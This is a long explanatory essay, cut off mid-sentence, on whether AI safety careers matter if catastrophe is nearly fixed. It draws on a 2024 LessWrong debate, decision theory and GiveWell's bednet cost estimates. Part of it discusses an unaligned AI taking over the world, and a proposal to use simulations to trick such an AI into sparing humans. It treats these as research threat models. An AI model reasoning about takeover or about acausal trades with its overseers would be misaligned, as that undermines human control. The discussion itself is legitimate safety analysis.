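# Does Work on AI Safety Matter if the Outcome Is Already Nearly Fixed?

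## What it means for an outcome to be nearly fixed

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Many people choose this work because they think it does more good than any other career they could choose. One objection is that if advanced AI will almost certainly turn out well, or almost certainly badly, then one person's work may change nothing, and that person could have saved lives in some other way.

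David Matolcsi raised the objection with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2024, in the comments under Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* on the discussion site LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also took part. Their argument relies on older ideas about causes, chances and rational choice.

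### Causing a result without making a difference to it

Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference site for law students, explains overdetermination with the example of a firing squad. Alice and Cynthia shoot Ben at the same moment, one in the heart and one in the brain. Each shot is sufficient to kill him, but neither is necessary, because he would have died from the other anyway. Most people would say that each woman killed Ben, yet neither made any difference to whether he lived.

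The case is awkward for lawyers because English and American courts usually test causation by asking whether the victim would have come to harm but for what the defendant did. Under this "but-for" test, a court would have to clear both Alice and Cynthia of killing Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts instead hold both people liable when each culpably did enough to cause the harm. They also impose liability when three people act and any two of them would have sufficed, even though none of the three was individually necessary.

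Philosophers have had similar trouble. David Lewis, whose theory opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" to what would have happened without it. He set simultaneous shootings aside because people have no clear judgments about them, and worked instead on a case in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other, who would have fired, sees her pull the trigger and stands down. The first assassin plainly caused the death, but the dictator would have died without her.

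Research is probably more like the two assassins than like the firing squad. A safety researcher may find a dangerous flaw in an AI system a month before another team would have. She caused the repair, but her *counterfactual difference*, meaning how much better or worse things go if she acts than if she does not, is that the repair happens a month earlier.

Whether someone caused an outcome may be what matters for assigning blame or credit. Someone choosing a career for the good it will do seems to need to know the counterfactual difference her work would make instead, and Matolcsi's objection assumes this. Derek Parfit changed his mind about whether she must consider anything else. He argued in 1984 that people must also consider the effects of what they do together, but withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do* (1988).

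An *overdetermined outcome* is one that would still happen even if any one contributing factor, such as one person's work, were different. People who cannot change such an outcome individually may still be able to change it together. If neither Alice nor Cynthia had fired, for example, Ben would have lived.

### Why the outcome might be nearly fixed

One reason an outcome may be nearly fixed is that it depends on facts nobody can change. Soares offered Matolcsi the example of a person who is split 50/50 between two hypotheses about computer science. On one, civilization can bumble its way into alignment. On the other, it is nowhere near capable enough. Whichever is true was true before anyone chose a career. The second hypothesis compares the difficulty of the problem with the ability of the people facing it, so a far more capable civilization could still succeed, but ours would have very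 little chance even with one more person working on the problem.

An outcome may also be nearly fixed because of what everyone else is doing. Researchers, companies and governments may already be taking so much care, or racing so hard, that one more careful person makes no difference. Soares's list of unknowns includes how far argument can move the population and how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted. An outcome fixed by other people's efforts is like Ben's death, since a large enough group could change it even though no single member can.

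The outcome may also depend on physical processes already under way, such as a fire that has grown too large for anyone to put out. Soares described people who can already hear self-replicating factories coming towards them as "very, very dead." He was much less sure about people living in 2024. He thought the answer depended on how much time remained and where the points of no return lay.

Matolcsi doubted that the outcome was anywhere near fixed. He pointed out that a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt the production of advanced chips, and that luck could help or hurt in many other ways that don't depend on the facts of computer science. He felt the world was more chaotic than Soares's view allowed. His objection was therefore conditional. He asked why Soares was working on AI safety if the outcome was as fixed as Soares believed.

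An outcome can be nearly certain even though someone could prevent it. A car rolling towards a cliff with its driver asleep is nearly certain to go over, but only because nobody is likely to pull the brake, which would stop it. In the sense that troubles a safety worker, a nearly fixed outcome is one that stays nearly certain whether or not she acts.

### Credence and physical probability

Suppose someone tosses a coin, lets it land, and covers it before anyone can look. Most people would say it has a 50% chance of being heads, and they would be right to, even though the outcome is already fixed. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls the sense that such a coin is half-likely to be heads "a fact about us, not a fact about the coin".

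A probability can be either a credence or a physical probability. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, which reflects her ignorance as well as any chance in the world. A *physical probability*, which philosophers usually call chance, is the probability that physics leaves open. Before a coin toss, both might be 50%. Once the coin has landed, the physical probability of heads is either 0% or 100%, while the credence of anyone who has not looked is still 50%.

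Physical probability also changes with time. Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start she may have a 42% chance of reaching the center by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed, and the chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45 lucky tosses have raised it to 78%. She reaches the center at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. The prospects for advanced AI could change similarly, so that a career in AI safety that would have mattered at one date comes too late at another.

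How should the two kinds of probability fit together? If a person knows the chance of something and has no better information about how it turned out, her credence should equal that chance. If she is unsure what the chance is, her credence should be an average of the possible chances, each weighted by how strongly she believes in it. Lewis gives a worked case. Suppose she has 27% credence that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% credence that it is 35%, and 51% credence that it is 80%. Then her credence in heads should be

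(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

The 62% figure combines the chances of heads under her three hypotheses. The chance isn't 62% under any of them, and nobody could work out the coin's actual chance from the combined figure.

A 20% credence that AI turns out well is also compatible with two different views. Someone with that credence may believe that the future is wide open and the physical chance of a good outcome is 20%. Or she may be 80% confident that the chance is close to 0 and 20% confident that it is close to 1, in which case she thinks the outcome is nearly fixed but doesn't know which way. Soares leaned towards the second view. Matolcsi quotes him as saying that a 20% chance of success is not the same as success in 20% of "Everett branches", and that his guess was that winning or losing was "grossly overdetermined".

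The branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), this view holds that when a quantum experiment has several possible results, all of them happen, each in its own world, or branch. Branches carry different weights, and an outcome's share of the total weight serves as its physical probability.

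Soares and Matolcsi argued in terms of branches, at one point over whether the share of good branches was as small as 2<sup>-75</sup>. The objection doesn't require many worlds, though. A reader who thinks there is only one world can read "share of branches" as "physical chance." If physics were deterministic, every physical probability would be 0 or 1, but people would still need credences to make decisions.

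### Expected value and marginal effect

A person who is unsure what her act will lead to can still compare it with other acts by working out an *expected value*. She takes the value of each possible result, multiplies it by the probability of that result, and adds up the products. For an act with possible results worth v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

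A rescue boat that has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people, and will otherwise save nobody, has an expected value of 20 lives. A boat that is certain to save 15 people has an expected value of 15. By this measure the first boat is the better choice, although it will very probably save nobody. In the version of this calculation in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the probabilities are the chooser's degrees of belief.

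The *marginal effect* of effort is the change that one more unit of it produces. For a career, it is the change the career makes in the probability of an outcome. An example from Lewis, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the definition needs probability. Someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source, with a dial that controls how many clicks will set the bomb off. Another person turns the dial so that fewer clicks are enough, and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded even if she hadn't touched the dial, but she raised the chance that it would. A safety worker hopes to lower the chance of a bad outcome, perhaps by a very small amount.

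A high probability of catastrophe does not by itself mean that work against it is worth a great deal. This table uses invented figures to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without one more safety career.

| Situation | Without her | With her | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe likely; no research could prevent it | 90% | 90% | None |
| Catastrophe likely; useful research is short of people | 90% | 89.999% | 1 in 100,000 |
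| Catastrophe unlikely; others already do all that helps | 10% | 10% | None |
| Catastrophe unlikely; nobody is working on a remaining weakness | 10% | 9.999% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, whether the risk started at 90% or at 10%. Nobody can lower a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points, but a single career is unlikely to come anywhere near that limit.

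The percentages in the table could be either credences or physical probabilities, and the choice can change the answer. Someone who fills it in with credences is averaging over every way the world might be, as far as she knows, including ways in which her work does nothing. If she uses physical probabilities instead, she is trying to describe the one world she lives in. Much of the disagreement between Matolcsi and Soares is about which of these a person should use when deciding what to do with her life.

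### The alternative career, and two rules for choosing

Matolcsi's proposed alternative was *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The money would go to charities that hand out insecticide-treated bednets to protect people from malaria. The comparison is appealing partly because the benefit of nets is fairly easy to estimate. Matolcsi thought a person could calculate without much trouble how many years of happy life such a career would save, which nobody can do for a career in AI safety.

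Two people who agreed on every number might still disagree about how to use them. On *causal decision theory* (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best expected effects. In working out the probability of each result, she counts only what her act would bring about, so the result's dependence on the act must be "causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). On Brian Hedden's closely related counterfactual decision theory, she considers what would happen if she did the act, whether or not the act would cause it.

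According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, including news about things the act does not cause. Effective Altruism Concepts' *causal and evidential approaches* gives the example that learning a friend is in a hospital makes it more likely that the friend has a broken leg, even though being in the hospital did not cause the break. Similarly, if many people reason much as she does, her decision to work on AI safety is evidence that others are deciding likewise, and under EDT their work counts in favor of her choice even though she did nothing to cause it.

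## The objection: if the outcome is fixed, give to bednet charities instead

Matolcsi argued in a post that people might survive even if an AI system with goals unlike ours took over the world. The question about bednets came up several comments into a disagreement over one number in that argument.

### What the post proposed

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* considers the possibility that humanity solves alignment and goes on to control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wanted our descendants in that future to run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, each detailed enough to fool the young AI inside it. If that AI takes over its simulated world but leaves the humans alone, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

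An AI that took over the real world could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it would give up one planet if the world was real and gain ten if the world was simulated. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would then do better by leaving people alive.

This is a trade between branches, in which humans in the branches where alignment succeeds compensate the AIs in the branches where it fails. A commenter on Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) had already suggested something similar, asking whether neighboring branches where humanity succeeds could provide the compensation for the rest. Soares was doubtful. He thought the survivors would struggle to work out what had killed the others, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. He also guessed that the survivors would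 get more from keeping a whole universe for themselves.

His other doubt, which Matolcsi quotes, was that the surviving branches might be too small a share of the total to offer enough in exchange.

### Where 2<sup>-75</sup> came from

Suppose a civilization survives only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all go the right way. Each event halves the share of branches in which it survives, so the final share is 2<sup>-75</sup>, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. Suppose also that the AI values physical matter in proportion to its quantity and to the share of branches that contain it. If the survivors gave the AI everything in their universe, the AI would value it at 2<sup>-75</sup> of a universe.

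Soares estimated that a star system is roughly 10<sup>-24</sup> of the resources within reach, and he said that survivors in this position would struggle to get even one star for the losers. His own estimate implies they could get about 26, because the chance of 75 coin tosses all landing heads is about 26 times 10<sup>-24</sup>. Both figures are rough, though, and 26 stars is still very little to get in trade for a universe.

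Matolcsi thought humanity's chances were much higher than that. He also saw no reason to consider only histories that split from ours in the present or later. For his plan to work, an AI needs to think it likely that some civilization roughly like ours succeeded, and that civilization's history could have split from ours 200 years ago.

The two of them then discussed what the number referred to over several comments. Soares had written of branches that split off close to "the last minute". Matolcsi took this to mean the last sixty seconds, and agreed that the outcome would be settled by then. Soares had chosen the phrase because it is vague about timescales. Greenblatt asked whether it could reach back to any time after he was born, which would cover many years. Matolcsi found the number very hard to believe if the phrase covered even five years, because he thought too much could change through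 luck in that time.

It was at this point that he asked why Soares did not earn money for bednets instead.

Soares later said that 2<sup>-75</sup> was the threshold at which survivors could no longer buy a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of our chances. He had applied it to the people who can already hear the factories coming because he thought nobody would dispute it in their case.

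Soares did have a guess about 2024. He thought that if Earth was in fact doomed, saving it would probably take more than 75 quantum events going the right way, though he had not considered this in detail and expected to be open to argument. He therefore took chances as small as 2<sup>-75</sup> seriously as a description of the world he might be living in, which is enough for Matolcsi's argument, but he did not give humanity so small a chance overall.

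### The argument

Matolcsi first made his case using Soares's birth. Quantum fluctuations determined that Soares was conceived rather than a less able sibling. If all the fluctuations of the last 50 years could change the probability of solving alignment by at most 2<sup>-75</sup>, then Soares's life's work could not change it by more than that either, because those fluctuations determined whether he would exist to do it.

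Soares answered that his claim was much more plausible over years than over decades. Fifty years is long enough to "reroll the population dice", so that different people are alive when AI arrives. Matolcsi thought that the distinction between years and decades was a false one, and gave a second version that needs only a single year. Its steps are these:

1. Chance events vary the amount of safety work that gets done. In some of the branches that split off from today, a given researcher will fall ill, die, or lose her career to a scandal within the year. In others she will stay healthy and get more done than usual.
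2. If the outcome is so nearly fixed that almost every branch ends the same way, then these differences in the amount of work hardly change the probability of a good outcome.
3. An hour of work does as much good when a person chooses to do it as when luck leaves her well enough to do it. A similar amount of deliberate work therefore hardly changes the probability either.
4. Bednets save a number of lives that people can estimate.
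5. So someone who believes that the outcome is this nearly fixed should give to bednet charities instead.

The argument treats luck as a kind of randomized trial. In a drug trial, a coin flip might decide which patients get the drug. Illness similarly keeps some researchers from working, mostly regardless of whether the world was going to be saved. If the branches with more research do no better than those with less, the research isn't helping.

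Step 1 requires tiny quantum events to grow into differences as large as an illness. Soares was fairly confident that over decades such events can change who is born. Greenblatt was very unsure how much a single quantum event changes. He later suggested that such events might act through the weather, which affects who gets sick and when. If quantum events had no such effects, every branch would contain the same amount of safety work, and step 2 would have no differences to compare. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a fully deterministic world, and Soares asked whether Matolcsi would give up on saving one.

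Step 3 is easier to accept for small amounts of work than for large ones. Matolcsi scales up from a few days to a year by assuming that a year of work does a hundred times as much good as a hundredth of a year, which may not be true of research. Someone who loses three or four days to influenza usually catches up, but losing a year may mean never finishing the project that mattered. The argument about Soares's birth avoids this problem because it compares a world with all of his work to a world with none of it.

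### Checking the numbers

Matolcsi thought it hard to argue that an important safety researcher has less than a 0.1% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or having a career-ending scandal. Smaller setbacks are much more common. He guessed that in a branch luckier than 90% of the others, Soares would do about 0.01 years (three to four days) more work in the coming year than in a branch of average luck.

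He then said that on Soares's view the probability of success could differ by less than 2<sup>-72</sup> between those two branches. He gave no derivation, but a simple argument leads to about the same figure. Suppose the extra days of work raised the probability of success by *d*. Each branch in the luckiest tenth would then have at least a probability *d* of success, so the average over all branches would be at least *d*/10. If the average is 2<sup>-75</sup>, *d* can be at most 10 × 2<sup>-75</sup>, or about 2<sup>-72</sup>.

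From this he concluded that a year of Soares's labor could lower the risk by at most 2<sup>-62</sup>. The arithmetic is a little off. A year is 100 times as long as 0.01 years, and

100 × 2<sup>-72</sup> ≈ 2<sup>-65</sup>.

His stated bound is about ten times looser than his figures support. He may have been thinking of the 0.1% and multiplied by 1,000, since 1,000 × 2<sup>-72</sup> is about 2<sup>-62</sup>. The error is in Soares's favor, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

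An even tighter bound, which doesn't involve illness, applies to a person who already works on safety and believes that the outcome is almost certainly bad. Her work cannot have added more to the probability of success than the whole of that probability. Soares, for example, goes on working in nearly every branch that splits off from today. If only 2<sup>-75</sup> of those branches turn out well, his work adds at most about 2<sup>-75</sup> to the probability of success, even if every good branch would have turned out badly without him.

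That shortcut fails when the outcome is almost certainly *good*, because then a researcher could in principle be the reason why. Suppose that only 2<sup>-75</sup> of branches end in catastrophe, and that illness again kills her before the year's work begins, in one branch out of every thousand. If her work that year prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have had a probability of, say, 1%, then 1% of the branches without her would end badly, and so would at least 1 in 100,000 of all branches. That is far more than 2<sup>-75</sup>, so her year of work can lower the risk by at most 1,000 × 2<sup>-75</sup>, which is again about 2<sup>-65</sup>. The objection therefore applies to optimists as much as to pessimists, although Matolcsi aimed it at a pessimist.

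A probability of 2<sup>-62</sup> is about 1 in 5 million trillion. If the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, lowering its probability by that much saves about two billionths of a life in expectation. Yet Matolcsi allowed that the work could still be worth doing at these exact numbers, "given the astronomical stakes", because he was counting future people too. If humanity survives and spreads through the universe, so many people could live later that even 2<sup>-62</sup> of their lives is a great many.

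Matolcsi thought there was a limit to this. He said that if Soares's made-up number had been 2<sup>-100</sup> instead of 2<sup>-75</sup>, it would be better for Soares to work on malaria. That change would shrink the value of a year's work by a further factor of about 34 million. Matolcsi gave no rule for where between those two numbers the answer changes. Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives would need to know how large the future could be before agreeing with him about either number.

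### Greenblatt's version

Matolcsi concluded from the tiny share of good branches that Soares's work was nearly worthless. Greenblatt reversed the argument, assuming that the work was worth something and concluding that the share could not be so tiny.

He supposed that Soares was 35 and that the probability of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. He meant this to be a very modest figure. He said a wildly lower true figure would be somewhat surprising and might be a reason for Soares to do something else.

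Greenblatt reasoned that 35 years ago, a single quantum event with even odds could have decided whether Soares, or someone equally useful, would exist. If it went the right way, it therefore lowered the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion. It goes the right way in half of all branches, so at least 1 branch in 20 billion must turn out well. Reaching that share takes one lucky event rather than 75, and the share is nearly two trillion times as large as 2<sup>-75</sup>.

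Soares could reply, as he had to Matolcsi, that 35 years is long enough for anything. Greenblatt therefore repeated the calculation for a branch point only ten years back. By then Soares has been born, but perhaps ten chance events could spare him an illness and so give him one more week of work. If his career lasts 20 years and each week of it does equal good, the extra week lowers the risk by

1/52 × 1/20 × 1/10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

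All ten events go the right way in only one branch out of 1,024. With that included, the share of good branches must be at least about 1 in 10 quadrillion, still more than three million times 2<sup>-75</sup>. Greenblatt added that there were surely more efficient uses for ten lucky events than one man's health.

The table compares the two sets of figures. The last column counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes that a takeover would kill all of them.

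| Piece of work | Largest or assumed reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A year of Soares's work, as Matolcsi stated the limit | At most 2<sup>-62</sup>, or 1 in 5 million trillion | At most 0.000000002 |
| The same year, with the multiplication corrected | At most 2<sup>-65</sup>, or 1 in 40 million trillion | At most 0.0000000002 |
| One extra week, on Greenblatt's assumption | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |
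| Soares's whole existence, on Greenblatt's assumption | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

Even Greenblatt's assumption would not justify a career in AI safety to someone who cares only about people alive today. A whole career would save less than one of those lives in expectation, and almost anyone with a well-paid job could save more by giving to bednet charities. His figure is low but still far above 2<sup>-75</sup>, which makes that smaller estimate look implausible. But anyone who wants to defend safety work without appealing to future generations has to believe in a much larger effect than his.

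The argument also has a gap, which Greenblatt pointed out himself. The 1 in 10 billion is a credence, averaged over possible facts about computer science, some of which would make Soares very helpful and some of which would make him useless. But 2<sup>-75</sup> was supposed to be a physical probability, in a world where those facts are already settled.

Suppose Soares is 99% confident that his work can do nothing, and 1% confident that it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million. The average reduction he expects is then 1 in 10 billion, the figure Greenblatt assumed. But if the 99% hypothesis is true, the share of good branches could be arbitrarily small. Greenblatt thought his argument was roughly right anyway, though he was not sure how to make it exactly right. Ben Pace, who had followed only part of the thread, suspected that the whole disagreement came from this difference between the average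 and the actual share of good branches.

### Two beliefs that do not fit together

Matolcsi and Greenblatt showed that it is hard to believe both that the physical probability of the less likely outcome is now astronomically small and that one person's work on AI safety changes that probability by enough to be clearly better than buying bednets. Someone who holds both beliefs can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. The argument doesn't show which is false, and a person confident enough in the value of safety work can use it, as Greenblatt did, to reject the claim that the outcome is fixed.

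Matolcsi also wanted Soares to do that, and was not trying to talk anyone out of safety research. When Soares asked what he was arguing for, Matolcsi answered that the probability of a good future was far higher than 2<sup>-75</sup>, and that if it wasn't, "we should probably work on something other than AI safety." He suggested 1 in a billion as an alternative. If that were the chance, safety work would still be worthwhile, and Soares would still have a good objection to the trade between branches.

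The figures in Matolcsi's post support that second claim. Leaving humans alive might delay an AI's expansion into space by a year, and he estimated that such a delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of everything it could reach. Survivors in one branch out of a billion could not make up that loss even with everything they owned. Greenblatt also said that a share of 1 in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". Soares did not need a number as extreme as 2<sup>-75</sup> to doubt that other branches would rescue us.

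A person might also try to keep both beliefs by appealing to correlated decisions, since others who reason the same way may live in worlds where the outcome is still open. Matolcsi anticipated this argument and thought Soares had ruled it out for himself by comparing that kind of credit to a child claiming a share in a fireman's rescue.

Soares did publicly concede a point to Matolcsi, but it was about simulations and did not affect the question about bednets. Soares had argued that survivors who wanted to rescue dead civilizations would waste nearly all their effort on civilizations that had never existed, because they could not tell the real ones from the merely plausible ones. Matolcsi proposed a bet on this. While they were working out the terms in private, he persuaded Soares that the survivors did not need to guess, since they could watch their own part of the universe for real species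 about to launch a dangerous AI. Soares then wrote that his earlier argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

Soares accepted part of what Matolcsi said about bednets. He agreed that in some of the worlds he found plausible, the chance of a good outcome from now on is well above 2<sup>-75</sup>, and said those worlds were the ones that motivated him. His guess about needing more than 75 lucky events applied only to the worlds that were already doomed. So he held the first of the two beliefs only about the doomed worlds, and he based his career on the worlds with better odds, without knowing which group ours belongs to.

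## What a career of giving to bednet charities achieves

The number of lives a person could save by giving to bednet charities sets the standard a career in AI safety has to meet.

### What it costs to save a life

In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets. The grant is meant to supply campaigns across the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell expects the money to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. Nets do more good in the Congo than in most places, because malaria would kill almost 0.9% of young children there every year without them. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for money that went to the same charity between 2022 and 2024.

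The 2026 grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programs, would have spent about $115 million on buying nets for the Congo and delivering them. With the grant, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about the same amount on delivery alone. An additional net therefore costs about $6, compared with an average purchase price of close to $2 in the Against Malaria Foundation's *Why US$2.00 per net?*.

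How do nets turn into lives? GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, on an earlier grant from December 2024, includes a short version of the calculation for Nigeria. It starts from $1 million:

1. Reaching a child under five costs $20.20, so the money reaches about 49,500 young children.
2. About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves roughly 38,500.
3. The nets protect them for about 1.2 years, or 46,000 child-years in all.
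4. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of these children per year, which comes to about 315 deaths.
5. Nets prevent 55% of those deaths, or about 170.

That is about $5,875 for each young child saved. GiveWell's final figure for Nigeria is lower, at $4,300 per life, mainly because nets also save older children and adults. The weights GiveWell gives to these deaths imply about 110 older people saved for every 170 young children. GiveWell then subtracts 15% because the grant may lead other funders to spend less, and 4% for factors specific to the charity. This leaves about 230 lives, which is consistent with $4,300 each. GiveWell also credits nets with raising protected children's incomes when they grow up, which a count of lives leaves out.

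### How far off the estimate could be

GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant is 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark it uses to compare programs. The middle half of its estimates falls between 5.4 and 20.8 times the benchmark. If that spread came entirely from the number of deaths prevented, the cost per life saved would range from about $3,200 to $12,000.

Much of the uncertainty is about how many children die of malaria, because countries where malaria is common keep poor records of causes of death. In the Nigerian example, GiveWell thinks the yearly death rate could easily be half or one and a half times its best guess. That range alone would put the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness anywhere from 7 to 22 times the benchmark.

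The evidence that nets work comes mainly from randomized trials. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies on a combined analysis of these trials, in which handing out nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. Mosquitoes have become more resistant to the insecticide since the trials, so GiveWell lowers its estimate of the effect by 5% to 30%.

GiveWell has also looked for the effect in the Congo by comparing children born in the year after a net campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that the children born afterwards were 16% less likely to die. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.3 points more, so this result alone does not rule out that the nets had no effect. It is consistent with GiveWell's model, which implies a fall of at most about 14%. GiveWell's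 *Podcast Episode 29* puts the fall at around a quarter, which is more than the model implies.

An error of a factor of two would not be surprising. *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (GiveWell, 2026) concludes that early grants to New Incentives, a charity that pays parents to have their babies vaccinated, did about twice as much good as GiveWell had predicted.

### The break-even probability

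Suppose someone gives $50,000 a year for 40 years, or $2 million in total. At $4,100 per life, she saves about 490 people. The *break-even probability* is the smallest change in the probability of catastrophe that makes a safety career as good, in expected lives, as this career of giving. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, it is

490 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 16 million.

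If saving a life costs $5,500, the older average, she saves about 360 people and the break-even probability is 1 in 22 million. That probability is 1 in 13 million at $3,200 per life and 1 in 49 million at $12,000.

These figures assume that the cost of saving a life stays the same for 40 years, but it may change. They also assume that she would give nothing if she worked on AI safety. If she would have given $10,000 a year anyway, the well-paid job adds only $40,000 a year in donations, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 20 million.

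Greenblatt's deliberately modest figure for Soares, 1 in 10 billion, is about 600 times too small to meet this standard. Whether a typical safety worker does better is a separate question, but 1 in 16 million is not an absurdly high bar. Someone without extreme views about AI could place a typical worker above or below it.

The probabilities that Matolcsi discussed are so much smaller that AI safety work can match bednet giving only if future people count. Dividing 490 lives by each probability gives the number of lives that would have to be at stake. The last column divides that number by 10<sup>24</sup>, the number of star systems implied by Soares's estimate of the resources within reach, to give the lives per star system.

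| Reduction in risk from a whole career | Lives that must be at stake | Lives per star system |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>-62</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 for every 440 systems |
| 2<sup>-75</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 |
| 2<sup>-100</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 620 million |

Matolcsi offered 2<sup>-62</sup> as the limit for a single year of Soares's work. A year of giving saves only about 12 people, so the number of lives at stake in that comparison can be 40 times smaller, about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

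Simple multiplication does not obviously support Matolcsi's view that Soares should switch to malaria if his career would lower the risk by only 2<sup>-100</sup>. If one star system in ten ever held eight billion people, as ours does now, such a career would still do more expected good than giving to bednet charities. Someone who agrees with Matolcsi on this point must either expect a future with fewer people than that or refuse to base decisions on such tiny probabilities.

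### Whether a donation can also change nothing

Like one more safety worker, one more donor may make no difference to the result. In a 2019 chapter on what they call the "hidden zero problem", Budolfson and Spears write the good that a donated dollar does as a product:

good per dollar given = (good per unit of the charity's activity) × (activity per dollar of its budget) × (change in its budget per dollar given).

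A charity can do very well on its activity and its costs even when a donation doesn't change its budget. Suppose a billionaire has decided that a net campaign will get exactly $276 million and will pay whatever other people don't. If someone else gives $50,000, the billionaire gives $50,000 less, and the same nets go to the same children. The purchase of those nets is overdetermined, as a good or bad result from AI may be. Budolfson and Spears add that one of the factors could even be negative, in which case the donation does harm.

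Bednet charities do have a donor of this size, Coefficient Giving, which distributes the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid $212 million of the 2026 grant, and recently raised the amount it will give to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's 15% deduction in Nigeria accounts for how public funders, such as the Global Fund and the US government, react to GiveWell's own grants, but not for the possibility that Coefficient Giving would make up for a missing donation.

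The billionaire can still spend the $50,000 on something else. Benjamin Todd argued in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* that small donors can roughly match large ones because their gifts free up large donors' money in this way. The effect of a gift then depends on how much good the freed money does. GiveWell will currently fund programs it rates at six times its benchmark. If the freed money goes to a program that only just qualifies, it does 6/16 as much good as the Congo grant. The career of giving then saves about 180 lives instead of 490, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 44 million.

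Many bednets also remain unfunded. The Against Malaria Foundation describes the remaining gap as large and estimates that full net coverage in 20 key countries would cost at least $1 billion a year. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that the Global Fund could not have covered the whole of the Congo, because it gives no more than 10% of its malaria money to any one country. A factor of exactly zero therefore seems unlikely, although a donor might reasonably expect to achieve less than the headline figure.

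GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates already include some chance that a donation buys no extra nets. In 2023 GiveWell thought there was a 20% to 60% chance that other funders would have replaced its spending on a given net campaign, so it lowered its estimates by 15% to 40%. In its example for Uganda, this and other adjustments raised the cost per death prevented from $3,400 to $5,000. The $5,000 figure averages over cases where others would have paid for the nets and cases where nobody would have. Anyone who relies on it accepts that a gift can be worth making even though it might buy no extra nets.

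### When nets come in large batches

A charity evaluator usually assumes that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one did. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) calls this "myopic marginalism" and argues that it often fails. In the paper's example, a farmer has a field full of rocks, each of which takes two people to lift. One worker alone lifts nothing. If the farmer concludes that the next worker will also lift nothing, she will never hire the two workers who could clear the field together.

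The *Shapley value* is a fair way to divide the credit for the rocks. It gives each worker the average of what she would add across every order in which the workers could arrive. If a rock takes two workers to lift, each adds nothing when she arrives first and a whole lifted rock when she arrives second, so each gets credit for half a rock. Côté and Steuwer point out that this calculation requires knowing how many workers a rock needs. Nobody knew in advance how many Chinese families would have to give up footbinding before the rest followed, so nobody could have calculated the value of persuading one more.

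Côté and Steuwer do not think bednets have this problem. They complain that evaluators undervalue charities that try to change customs or institutions, but accept that the benefits of handing out nets rise smoothly with the money spent. They are mostly right about nets, although a net only helps a child if someone delivers it. In 2024 GiveWell set aside about $10 million to buy 4.4 million nets for Ituri province, on the condition that money for delivery could be found. The following year it recommended another $9.6 million to run the campaign. Côté and Steuwer's example of a water treatment plant is similar. The plant cleans no water until someone has paid to build it, and after that each extra day of running it does about as much good as the last.

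Buying nets in large batches need not lower the average value of a donation. Suppose that nets only reach people in batches costing $10 million, each of which saves about 2,400 lives. A donor gives $50,000 without knowing how close the charity is to completing the next batch. Her gift has a 1 in 200 chance of completing it, and

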